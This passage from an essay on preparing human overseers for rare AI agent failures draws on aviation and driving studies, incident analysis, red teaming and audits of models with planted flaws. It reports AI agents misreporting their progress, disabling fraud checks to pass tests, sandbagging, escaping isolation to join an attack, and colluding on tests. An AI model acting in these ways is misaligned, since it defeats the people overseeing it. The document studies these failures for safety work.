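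The frame also affects which of her skills she uses. She may know exactly how to deal with a double payment, but she is likely to think of that knowledge only when she believes she is looking at one. This could explain why trained people sometimes don't do what they were trained to do. Experience may help partly because someone who has seen the agent cause a double payment already has that explanation available, while someone meeting the problem for the first time has to work it out.

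### How stress and lack of time get in the way

Surprise often comes with startle, an involuntary bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) reports that startle can impair people's ability to process information for 30 to 60 seconds. Startle also disrupts simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10. If the threat persists, a fuller stress reaction follows.

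People can also be surprised without being startled, for example when a subtle fault develops slowly or when something they expected does not happen. Diarra and colleagues add that people take longer to reassess a situation the further it is from what they expected.

The distinction between startle and surprise matters because some overseers work among alarms and others at a desk. A line of code is unlikely to startle the payments reviewer, though it may surprise her. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two effects separately. They had 26 professional pilots fly eight simulated scenarios, including an engine failure, a false stall warning and a heavy piece of cargo breaking loose. While flying, the pilots heard a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd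 numbers and twice for even ones. Pilots who reported more startle responded more slowly. Those who reported more surprise were not significantly slower, although the researchers had expected them to be.

This is mildly encouraging for desk-based overseers, but the number task measured how quickly pilots processed simple information in the 28 seconds after an event, not whether they found the right explanation for it. Several scenarios also required no corrective action, so a pilot could remain puzzled without harming the flight.

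Urgency also seems to matter. In *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*, Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025) gave 27 trainees two unexpected problems in a simulated single-engine aircraft: an instrument failure that they could work around and a stall that needed immediate action. The trainees' average deviation from the required heading, height and speed was about 14% larger with the stall. Some of that gap probably came from the stall itself, which would push any aircraft off its height and speed.

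In a second experiment, 25 trainees flew a less familiar twin-engine simulator. An engine failure made their flying worse and raised their heart rate and anxiety, while a minor instrument failure had little effect. Both the aircraft and the emergency had changed since the first experiment, so Peng and colleagues could not show how much familiarity mattered. But the small effect of the minor failure suggests that an unexpected problem affects people less when they have time to deal with it.

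### Familiar emergencies that come as a surprise

A pilot could fail in an emergency because she never learned the right response, or because she did not recognise when to use it. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) looked for the second problem in pilots who had clearly learned the responses. They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator and gave them emergencies they had practised. Diarra and colleagues list these as a stall, wind shear and an engine failure on take-off.

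*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 pilots in an experiment responded correctly to each emergency when it matched their training exercises. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in ways that differed from training, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. Landman and colleagues note that pilots in the experiment also took longer to respond to an event when it was unexpected.

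Geven, an airline pilot, said that routine drills leave out practice in recognising an emergency in its many forms. An employer who tested these pilots only with the standard exercises would have seen a perfect score and missed the problem. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of surprise. Some of the unfamiliar versions may have been harder, and Landman and colleagues note that the researchers did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

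Landman and colleagues dealt with both difficulties by giving the same pilots the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover, the pilot has to push the nose down, which can feel wrong in an aircraft that is already losing height.

Twenty airline pilots with an average of almost 7,000 flying hours took part. After a briefing on the recovery procedure, they practised eight recoveries in the simulator, four of them from stalls. For the anticipated stall, the researchers told each pilot that something would make the aircraft stall when it crossed a landmark. For the surprise stall, they said the next part of the session was about spatial disorientation, and asked the pilot to climb at the landmark and pay attention to how it felt. Just before the landmark, they asked for a rating on a sickness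 scale next to the throttles, and the stall began while the pilot was looking away from the displays. Half the pilots met the surprise stall first.

The researchers then checked the flight data against four criteria based on the recovery procedure.

| Part of the recovery | Pilots who met the criterion, stall anticipated | Pilots who met it, stall a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
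| Started by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed down promptly and pulled up gently enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help hold the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot met more criteria when surprised than when warned. On average, pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond to the surprise stall and lost 1,693 feet of altitude, compared with 2.0 seconds and 1,508 feet for the anticipated stall. They rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 for the unexpected stall and 1.4 for the anticipated one. One pilot said afterwards that he had a different "mental image" of what was coming and "had to switch".

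The pilots had practised the procedure minutes earlier and had the same knowledge both times, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap. Anyone who assesses overseers by asking them to explain a procedure or carry it out on request could easily overestimate how many will use it in a real failure.

The results were less alarming than the table may suggest, because every pilot recovered and none came near a critical safety limit. A pilot could also fail the second criterion by rolling the wings level hard while pushing the nose down, which is imperfect but far from disastrous. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that the distraction probably lengthened the response times. They also could not rule out that fully proficient pilots would cope better with surprise, since many pilots in the study missed criteria even when warned.

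Simulators let researchers repeat an event exactly and change only what people expect, which is hard to do elsewhere. They are less effective at causing fear. The pilots in this experiment reported no significant increase in anxiety when the stall surprised them, and a real emergency would presumably be much more stressful.

### Silent failures in automated driving

An overseer can recognise an emergency from a clear sign, such as a stall warning or a failed engine. In a silent failure, the system goes wrong without any alert, so the overseer has to notice the problem before responding to it. Drivers who supervise automated steering have only seconds to do this.

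Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, had people supervise a simulated car as it steered itself round a bend. At some point in each 15-second trial, the steering developed a constant error and the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. The researchers measured how long the driver had left at that moment before the car would leave the road:

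time left at takeover = time available when the failure began − reaction time

A reaction time does not show whether an overseer was quick enough unless we also know how much time was available. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds has 3.2 seconds left if 4.7 were available, but only half a second if 2 were. Drivers reacted more slowly to gentle failures than to severe ones, so they used up some of the extra time that a gentle failure gave them.

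Reaction times also depended on whether drivers had a simultaneous memory task, and they varied both between drivers and from one trial to the next. Averages can hide this variation, but the slowest responses matter most if a car leaves the road after 3 seconds. Mole and colleagues' statistical model accounts for the variation and predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

That prediction may be optimistic for a first failure, because drivers went through dozens of trials and every trial contained a steering error, though sometimes a negligible one.

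*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports worse results from 32 people in another simulator. When the automated steering reached its limit in a bend, all of them drifted into the oncoming lane. In a second scenario, the car braked for no reason. Drivers could override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 failed to do so. The researchers had given 16 of the participants the kind of information found in a vehicle manual, so at least nine of the 25 who failed had that information.

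When every participant fails, as they did in the bend, the task is probably more at fault than the people. Better preparation might have helped some of them, but there may not have been enough time for anyone to recover. Designers can give people more time to respond, and should do so before expecting drivers to perform better.

Researchers at Volvo came closer to staging a true first failure. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track. Seventy-six of them supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation did not respond to the obstacle, so the driver had to.

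Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. The researchers had explained the system's limitations and told drivers they were responsible for supervising it. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but some still crashed. The researchers concluded that an engaged driver has to understand the need to act, and that looking at the threat is not enough.

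These drivers had noticed the evidence of a failure but misunderstood what it required of them. In terms of frames, they may have seen a car that was about to deal with an obstacle, as they had come to expect after half an hour without a problem. Only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed, some without ever putting their hands on the wheel.

The payments reviewer could make the same mistake. She might see that a change writes to the table of paid merchants but assume that a later check will stop a double payment. Eye tracking would show that she had read every line. Warning her that the agent can make mistakes may not help much, since the Volvo drivers had been given an equivalent warning.

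The test track has a clear advantage over a simulator because people sat in a real car as it approached an obstacle. But each driver can have only one first failure, so researchers need many drivers to estimate the crash rate. With 21 crashes among 76 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. Drivers also had only half an hour to get used to a reliable system, and we can't tell from this experiment how they would respond after a year.

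*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) reanalysed data from 54 of the drivers who met a stationary object and identified three patterns of behaviour before the conflict that were associated with crashing. If that result holds up, an organisation might be able to spot some unprepared overseers from how they behave while everything is going well.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the aircraft's Pitot probes, the tubes that measure its airspeed. The speed readings became wrong, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

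The pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. A sustained stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft then stalled and fell. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French aviation accident investigator, reconstructs what the pilots may have been thinking. They quickly realised that they had lost their speed information but did not connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. When the stall warning sounded, neither mentioned it.

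The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed the aircraft was going too fast. He could hear the air rushing past and feel the aircraft shaking, and an arrow on his display indicated that it was accelerating. Fifty-one seconds after the stall warning began, he said "I have the impression we have speed" and reduced the thrust to idle. He also kept making nose-up inputs, which would slow an aircraft that was going too fast but make a stall worse. Yet he had earlier applied full thrust, which made more sense if he thought the aircraft was stalling, so he seems to have been acting on two incompatible explanations.

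Some of the evidence did little to help the pilot choose between a stall and excessive speed. A stall shakes the aircraft, but many pilots also wrongly associate shaking with excessive speed. A surprised person can gather several pieces of evidence that seem to support the wrong explanation but also fit the right one.

Lack of experience was only part of the problem. The blocked probes started the emergency, but the equipment failure was brief, and it neither made the aircraft impossible to fly nor forced it into a stall. The speed reading on the flying pilot's side was about to become valid again when his colleague, trying to help, switched it to another source that was still wrong.

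The displays made the situation much harder to understand. No message indicated that the speed measurements were unreliable, and the messages that did appear changed quickly. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the sustained stall warning, which may have made other sounds harder to pick out. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to point the aircraft, disappeared and then reappeared with a slight nose-up instruction.

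The stall warning became misleading. It stopped when the measured airspeed fell very low, even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot pushed the nose down, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he apparently responded by pulling the nose up, which stopped the warning. Even a pilot who had experienced many stalls might have found this confusing.

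A procedure for unreliable airspeed existed, and it included turning off the flight director. The BEA considered it technically adequate. However, unreliable airspeed can show up in many ways, and the procedure's wording made it hard for crews to connect it with what they saw in flight. Some crews thought it was unnecessary, or even inappropriate at high altitude. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had nonetheless considered the risk under control, partly because the procedure existed.

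The pilots also lacked relevant experience. Both had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on another Airbus, the A320. Those exercises took place at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before a stall is larger than at cruising altitude, and the trainees knew the stall was coming and had prepared their response. The two pilots had also practised losing airspeed information, but in a version where the readings disagreed and no warnings sounded. Like the pilots in Casner's experiment, they had trained for an emergency that looked different from the one they met.

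Air France's aeronautical manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight. The BEA thought the pilots' climb was a likely sign that they had not fully absorbed this theory. Bainbridge had warned that people retain little of what they learn in a classroom if they never use it.

The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He could probably hear the stall warning and feel the shaking on the way, but he did not identify the stall either. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. He had not seen how the situation developed, and he had no time to ask. The BEA thinks that by about then, only an extremely purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered the aircraft. Calling in someone more senior is a natural plan for a rare failure, but that person starts as late as any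 overseer summoned by an alarm.

The BEA had recordings of the cockpit conversation and flight data, which is more than most organisations have after a failure. It still could not observe what the pilots believed, and it qualifies many of its explanations with "possible" or "likely". A report on a single accident can show how training, displays, procedures and faults combined in a real emergency, but not how often people in that position would fail or what would have happened if one of those factors had differed.

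### Crews who kept control after the same failure

Before the flight 447 accident, other pilots had lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising in A330s and A340s. The BEA compared those flights with flight 447 and found that the automatic systems had disconnected in much the same way. Stall warnings sometimes sounded on the earlier flights too, but none of the known cases involved a significant departure from the flight path.

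Those crews did not all understand the problem better than the crew of flight 447. Many did not apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Crews also tended to treat the stall warning as false, and the BEA thought others could easily fail to react to a first brief warning, as flight 447's had. But these brief warnings did not endanger the flight if the aircraft's pitch and thrust stayed roughly the same. A crew could get through the failure by keeping the aircraft steady until the speed readings came back, even without knowing why they had been lost.

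These flights make the accident look less inevitable, because they are evidence that an inexperienced person can meet a confusing failure without making it worse. They also suggest that an overseer can sometimes survive a failure without diagnosing it. In these cases, a good first response was to avoid large changes while working out what was wrong.

That response will not suit every failure. Once flight 447 had stalled, holding it steady would have been fatal, and the pilot had to push the nose down. If the payments reviewer sees a suspicious change before release, she can hold it without knowing exactly what is wrong, and the worst result is a delay. If the faulty change is already live and paying merchants twice, waiting costs money, so she needs to act.

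Ordinary surprises also end well far more often than accident reports suggest. Diarra and colleagues cite a search of a US database of aviation incident reports from 1994 to 2013 that found 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle, and they note that surprise is quite frequent in flying and rarely affects the outcome. In the experiments, all of Landman's pilots recovered from the surprise stall, and most of the drivers on the Volvo test track avoided the obstacle.

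But successful recoveries can also mislead an organisation. After the earlier airspeed failures, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities concentrated on replacing probes and preventing ice from blocking them. Because the flights had ended safely, they did not examine why crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure. To find out whether its overseers are prepared, an organisation should therefore look at how they handled the failures that ended well, including what they thought was happening and whether they took the right action partly by luck.

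## Finding the failures to prepare for

Training an overseer for rare failures first requires a list of the kinds that might occur, with example cases of each. The payments company could start with its own records and then work out on paper what else could go wrong. It could then try to make the agent fail, generate situations that have not arisen yet, and build faulty copies of the agent to study. Records come first because they take fairly little effort to search and the failures in them actually happened. The other methods can uncover failures that nobody has seen, but they depend more on what someone thought to look for.

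### Incident and near-miss records

A near miss is a failure that a person or luck stopped before it did harm. Near misses deserve as much detail as incidents, because the person who caught one can explain how they spotted it. At the payments company, fifty reviewers would together expect 44 serious failures a year. If they caught 38%, the rate worked out earlier for an ideal reviewer, the company would have about 17 near misses a year. The other 27 faulty changes would go live, and the company would learn of them only if someone traced the damage back to the change.

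Records therefore over-represent failures that are easy to notice. A merchant who does not get paid complains the same day, while one who loses a penny on every refund may never find out. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential failures in deployed AI are hard to notice. They look plausible, they spread across several components, and organisations get used to them before recognising them as hazards. This perspective piece does not estimate how common such failures are.

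Many records also leave out what an overseer would need to know. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that existing reporting processes are insufficient for understanding incidents involving AI agents, and that structured information such as the user's prompts would help people find the causes.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. If this failure were recorded only as "task not completed", an overseer would learn nothing about how it happened. A useful record would include the renaming and the misdirected message, because someone could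 have stepped in at either point.

Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The error typically entered 18% of the way through a run, long before its symptom appeared. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. That neglected evidence may be the most valuable part of an example case, since an overseer could learn to look for it.

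One kind of failure did not fit any of the existing labels. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A plain text search of the logs revealed this. A company that only sorts new incidents into its existing categories could overlook something similar for years.

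A language model did the run-by-run analysis and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs, so those percentages are approximate. The count of filter failures does not depend on the model's judgement. The analysis also required so much reading that the team completed fewer than half of the roughly 200 available runs before its budget ran out, and it skipped seven logs that were too long to read in one go.

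A company can extend the list with little effort by adding other organisations' incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 44 entries in June 2026. It covers only incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, so a company that relied on it alone would not prepare its reviewers for honest mistakes, such as an error in a refund calculation.

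### Structured hazard analysis

Hazard analysis means predicting failures by working through a system's design. In systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, such as paying out money the company does not owe. They then draw the people and software that give instructions within the system, and ask how each instruction could lead to a loss. STPA has four standard possibilities to check. For the instruction "pay this merchant", they might produce these entries:

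| How the instruction could go wrong | A faulty change that would cause it |
|---|---|
| The system does not give it when it should | Payouts skip merchants whose names contain an accent |
| The system gives it when it should not | A retry after a network error pays the merchant again |
| The system gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The payout leaves before the fraud check finishes |
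| The system stops too soon or carries on too long | A batch stops halfway, but the code marks every merchant in it as paid |

For each entry, the analysts ask what might cause the failure and what the reviewer would see. An entry that reads "merchant paid twice" doesn't help a reviewer much until someone writes a change that would cause the double payment, with the kind of description the agent would attach.

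This method can uncover failures that nobody has experienced, and it forces people to consider dull parts of the system that they might otherwise ignore. It does not show how often each failure would occur. It also can't cover anything missing from the diagram, so engineers who wrongly believe that two services are independent will leave out the failures the services share. The main drawback is that it takes time from people who know the system well, and they have to repeat some of the work whenever the agent gets a new permission.

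### Searching for inputs that make the system fail

The company can test some of the analysts' guesses by trying to make the agent fail. In adversarial search, often called red teaming, people or other AI systems write many inputs designed to break a system and keep the ones that cause failures. A second model could write thousands of slightly different requests asking the agent to speed up the refund code. A test system could then run the agent's changes and count the merchants paid twice.

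A successful search shows how the current version of the agent actually fails, including the reassuring description that comes with the faulty code, whereas a mock-up reflects how an engineer imagines the agent would fail.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that searches can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, and can miss others by varying the wrong part of the input or stopping at a mediocre result. Before adding a failure to the list, someone should therefore check whether ordinary work could produce the input that caused it.

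What a search finds also depends on its starting instructions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained hidden flaws into 56 language models and had an AI investigator look for them. The investigator found the flaw in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. It found slightly fewer, 30.9%, when it also had results from Petri, a tool that turns written starting instructions into long test conversations. Petri helped with models that deferred to users too readily, which the investigator identified in 41 of 64 attempts instead of 17. But for a hidden behaviour concerning animal welfare, successes fell from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues say Petri was limited by its default instructions, which mostly concern opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. A payments company that used those instructions unchanged would probably learn little about failures involving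 refunds.

Search takes computing time and needs a reliable way to recognise a failure. If the test system relies on the same automatic checks as the agent, it will miss silent defects, such as the ignored refunds in the coding experiment described earlier. A better model for writing inputs isn't always worth the money. In one example from Jones and colleagues, a cheap model that wrote ten times as many inputs was the better choice for a fixed budget.

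### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

A search that finds no failure does not show that none will happen once the agent handles far more requests. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast such failures. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so every request has its own probability of producing the failure, which they call its elicitation probability. A request that looks safe after one try might still produce the failure once in a thousand tries. Most of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities.

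Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. They estimate that factor from the ten highest probabilities in a test and use it to predict Q(n) for larger n.

Suppose the payments company writes 1,000 requests in which switching off a fraud check would make a failing test pass, and runs each one many times. With invented results, the forecast might look like this:

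| Requests, n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% | Forecast |

The second column falls by a third at each step. The company should expect the worst of 100,000 such requests to make the agent switch off the check about one time in eight, even if it has never found a request on which the agent usually does so.

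Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is precise enough to distinguish a failure that is likely this year from one that probably won't occur in decades, but the true value behind a forecast of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. In their tests of the single worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates worry them more than overestimates because they give developers a false sense of security.

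The forecast assumes that later requests resemble the ones in the test, and the largest simulated deployments were only about a thousand times the size of the test. Someone also has to think of a failure, such as the agent switching off a fraud check, before the company can forecast how often it will happen.

Measuring a small probability takes many runs. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this by reading the probabilities of particular words directly from the model. A company that rents its agent may be unable to do that. To reduce the number of runs, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes steering a model towards harmful outputs so that they appear often, then correcting the estimate for the steering. The steered outputs might also serve as example cases, though someone would have to check that the unsteered agent could plausibly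 produce them.

### Generated scenarios

Some situations are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Waymo's driverless cars have covered nearly 200 million miles but will rarely encounter a tornado. Waymo (2026) describes a "world model" that generates simulated drives, including the camera images and laser measurements that the car's sensors would record. Engineers can ask in ordinary language for a tornado, an elephant or furniture floating in a flooded street. They can also rearrange the roads and vehicles, change what the car did in a recorded drive to see what would have happened, or turn dashcam footage into a simulation.

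The underlying model learned from a large and varied set of videos, so it can produce scenes that no Waymo car has recorded. By contrast, *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes simulators that reconstruct a scene from a past drive as constrained by their source data and weak on novel scenes. Waymo uses its generated scenes to prepare its driving software, but similar ones could show a remote operator what an emergency might look like.

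A generated scene can look real but get important behavior wrong. For example, a realistic-looking elephant might walk past the car when a real one would charge. Waymo calls its scenes highly realistic, but its announcement includes no measurements of how closely events in them match events on the road. Waymo also acknowledges that longer simulations are harder to compute and keep stable, although a more efficient version of the model helps. This could make it difficult to simulate failures that develop slowly.

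The payments company faces the same difficulty, even though its simulation doesn't involve pictures. It could simulate a day on which a partner bank reverses all its settlements, then test the agent's changes against that day in a copy of the payment system. But if its engineers assume that reversals arrive in the same order as the original payments, and the real bank sends them out of order, a change that would fail in reality might pass the simulation. Reviewers who practised on the simulation could also learn the wrong warning signs, which Bainbridge feared would happen when trainers simulate faults that nobody has seen.

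Generated cases also tend to reflect the assumptions of whoever requests them. Waymo's generator may be able to produce almost anything, but someone still had to think of asking for an elephant. An AI model could write the requests instead, which would probably add variety, but a model similar to the agent might leave out the situations that the agent handles badly. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that models trained on AI-generated data lose rare cases and drift towards typical ones. A stock of cases could narrow in the same way if people kept generating new cases from old generated ones.

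The company could check for some of this by withholding its ten most recent real incidents from the people who generate cases, then counting how many of the ten they anticipated. It could also ask reviewers to tell real faulty changes from generated ones. If reviewers can do this easily, perhaps because the generated code has unusually tidy comments, overseers may learn to recognise the comments instead of the fault.

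### Systems built with a known flaw

Nobody knows for certain which flaws an auditor has missed in a real system, so researchers train a flaw into a language model on purpose and ask other people to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found the hidden objective that the organisers had planted.

A later team of human auditors did much worse. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two were "sandbagging", meaning they did worse on some tests than they could have. The other three were sound but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one of the two flawed models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. They then spent another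 80 person-hours in which they could train the models further, and still classified only two of the five correctly.

The practice of including sound models with odd habits is worth copying. If every strange-looking change in the payments company's stock were faulty, reviewers could do well in training by flagging anything strange, and would then delay a lot of good work. The stock should therefore include sound changes that look suspicious. It should also include several versions of each failure, so that nobody learns to recognise only one.

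These exercises take a lot of work. In their first 160 hours, the auditors spent an average of 32 hours on each model, and building the models took additional time. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models, including those from an earlier trial, are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed in general.

Planted flaws may not resemble natural ones either. Sheshadri and colleagues planted flaws by training some models on documents that described the flaw and others on conversations that demonstrated it. The investigator's best tool found up to 86.6% of the flaws in the models trained on documents, but helped much less with those trained on conversations. An auditor's success rate may therefore depend heavily on the method used to plant the flaw.

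An auditor can also spend days on one model, while the payments reviewer has 2.4 minutes for each change. She only needs a flawed system's output. The company could train a copy of its agent to switch off fraud checks occasionally, and collect hundreds of faulty changes with known answers. If it can't train the agent, it could instruct it to make the mistake, although the results might be less natural. Either way, the company would have to keep the faulty copy well away from live payments.

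### Estimating what the list still misses

Even after all this work, some failures will be missing from the list. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a rough idea of how much they matter:

chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of incidents

If a company has recorded 60 incidents, and 18 kinds appear only once among them, then an estimated 30% (18 ÷ 60) of further incidents will be of a kind it has not seen before. This estimate treats each recorded incident as if it had arrived last. The incident would have been new only if none of the other 59 was of the same kind, which is true of 18 of the 60.

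At the invented payments company, with its 20 equally likely kinds of failure, only about three kinds would appear exactly once in 60 incidents, giving an estimate of just 5%. A company that found 18 kinds that appeared only once would have good reason to think that its failures came in far more than 20 kinds, most of them very rare.

With so few incidents, the estimate could easily be off by 15 percentage points in either direction. It also depends on how people sort the incidents. If they count double payments after a refund and double payments after a retry as separate kinds, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. For preparing overseers, it makes sense to treat two failures as the same kind if a reviewer would notice them by the same signs and respond in the same way. The count leaves out failures that nobody noticed, so the 30% applies only to incidents the company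 would record. It also doesn't measure how harmful the new kinds of failure would be.

The estimate assumes that future incidents come from the same source as past ones, which is no longer true after a model update. A new version of the agent may stop making some mistakes and start making others, so incidents from the old version no longer show which kinds are common. The company could start counting again, but it would probably update the agent again before it reached 60 incidents. At 44 failures a year, that would take about 16 months, even if the company recorded every one.

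Past updates may be a better guide. Suppose the company looks at the first five incidents after each of its last four updates and finds that 9 of those 20 were of kinds it had never seen. It should then expect something closer to 45% than 30% after the next update, though 20 incidents is a small sample. It can also run the requests in its stock through the new version to see which old failures remain.

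Sometimes a new failure is unlike anything on earlier lists. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes that typical public cases six months earlier involved single agents, so a list built from published incidents would probably have missed this kind of failure.

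Testing has a similar gap. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation says that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do, and that tests of a single agent can't show how a large group would develop. Hazard analysts can at least ask what would happen if any two parts that should be separate were not. At the payments company, one copy of the agent might write a change while another writes the tests for it. If the two could communicate, a faulty change might come with tests designed to let it through, and a reviewer who trusted the tests would have no warning.

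## Deciding what to leave to a person and designing the handover

Once the payments company has a list of failures, it must decide who or what should respond to each one. Training reviewers for all of them would take a long time, and some failures happen too fast for training to help. In other cases, software could stop the harm by itself, and a person would only need to find the cause afterwards.

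### Sorting failures by the time available

Bainbridge sorted failures in process plants largely by how long an operator would have to respond. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut down automatically. Some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, can't stop, so a person or a machine has to stabilise them. An operator can respond manually if the process can wait several minutes while they work out what is happening.

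If operators have less time than that, they may be able to "buy time" with a response they have practised until it is automatic. Bainbridge's conditions were that operators practise often on a realistic simulator and that designers understand the failures well enough to be sure the practised responses cover every category. The second condition is hard to meet for an AI agent, because nobody can list all the ways it might fail. If the response involves more actions than a person can take in time, the machine should take some of them and a highly practised operator the rest.

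Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. Bainbridge thought that nobody should build a plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. This rules out the common compromise of making a person the safeguard because the designers could not think of anything else.

For a silent failure, some of the available time passes before anyone knows there is a problem. A rough calculation is

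spare time = time until serious harm − time to notice − time to understand − time to decide and act

Suppose a faulty change goes live 40 minutes before the payments company sends its next batch of payouts. An alarm sounds after 5 minutes, and a reviewer gets to it 10 minutes later. She needs 20 minutes to understand the problem and another 10 to get permission to stop the payouts. The total is 45 minutes, so she is 5 minutes too late. If she could stop the payouts herself in 1 minute, she would have 4 minutes to spare. Giving her that authority would help more than a course that made her slightly faster at reading code. The company should do this calculation with slow but plausible times instead of averages.

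### Four questions for each failure

The company can decide what to leave to a person by answering four questions about each failure.

1. **Can the system reach a safe state by itself?** A safe state is a condition, such as stopped or held, in which the system can wait without causing harm. If the system can get there cheaply, it should do so before calling anyone.
2. **How long would a person have?** If the spare time is negative, the company needs an automatic response or a way to create more time.
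3. **Can anyone undo the action?** If so, the system can act first and a person can check later. If not, the check has to come before the action.
4. **Can the system detect that it needs help?** If not, the company needs a separate check, or a person who looks without waiting for an alarm.

A state may be safe only for a limited time. An hour's delay in a payout would harm few merchants, but a week's delay might leave a small shop unable to pay its staff. Every hold therefore needs a deadline by which someone must decide what to do.

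Here are possible answers for three failures at the payments company.

| Failure | Safe state | Time a person has | Can the company undo it? | Can software detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A retry after a network error pays merchants twice | Hold the batch of payouts | Until the next batch leaves | Partly, as some merchants will not return the money | Yes, by comparing payouts with the amounts owed |
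| The agent switches off a fraud check to make a test pass | Refuse any payment that has no fraud-check result | Seconds, once a criminal tries a payment | Rarely | Yes, if someone has listed the checks that must run |
| Each refund is a penny short | None needed | Weeks | Yes, by crediting the merchants | Only if someone compares total refunds with what they should be |

For the double payments, software should compare each batch with the amounts owed and hold the batch if they differ. Bainbridge recommended generally checking the effects of actions, since this avoids assumptions about how they came about. A check on payouts would catch double payments caused by a retry, a renamed column or something nobody had imagined. A person would then find the cause and decide which payouts to release.

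Nobody can step in within seconds to stop a fraudulent payment, so the payment system itself should block any payment that has not passed the fraud check. The drawback is that a breakdown in the fraud service would stop every payment, though this would also make the failure obvious within a minute. The company could then involve people earlier by sending any change that affects a fraud check to a fraud specialist, who would have time to review it before release.

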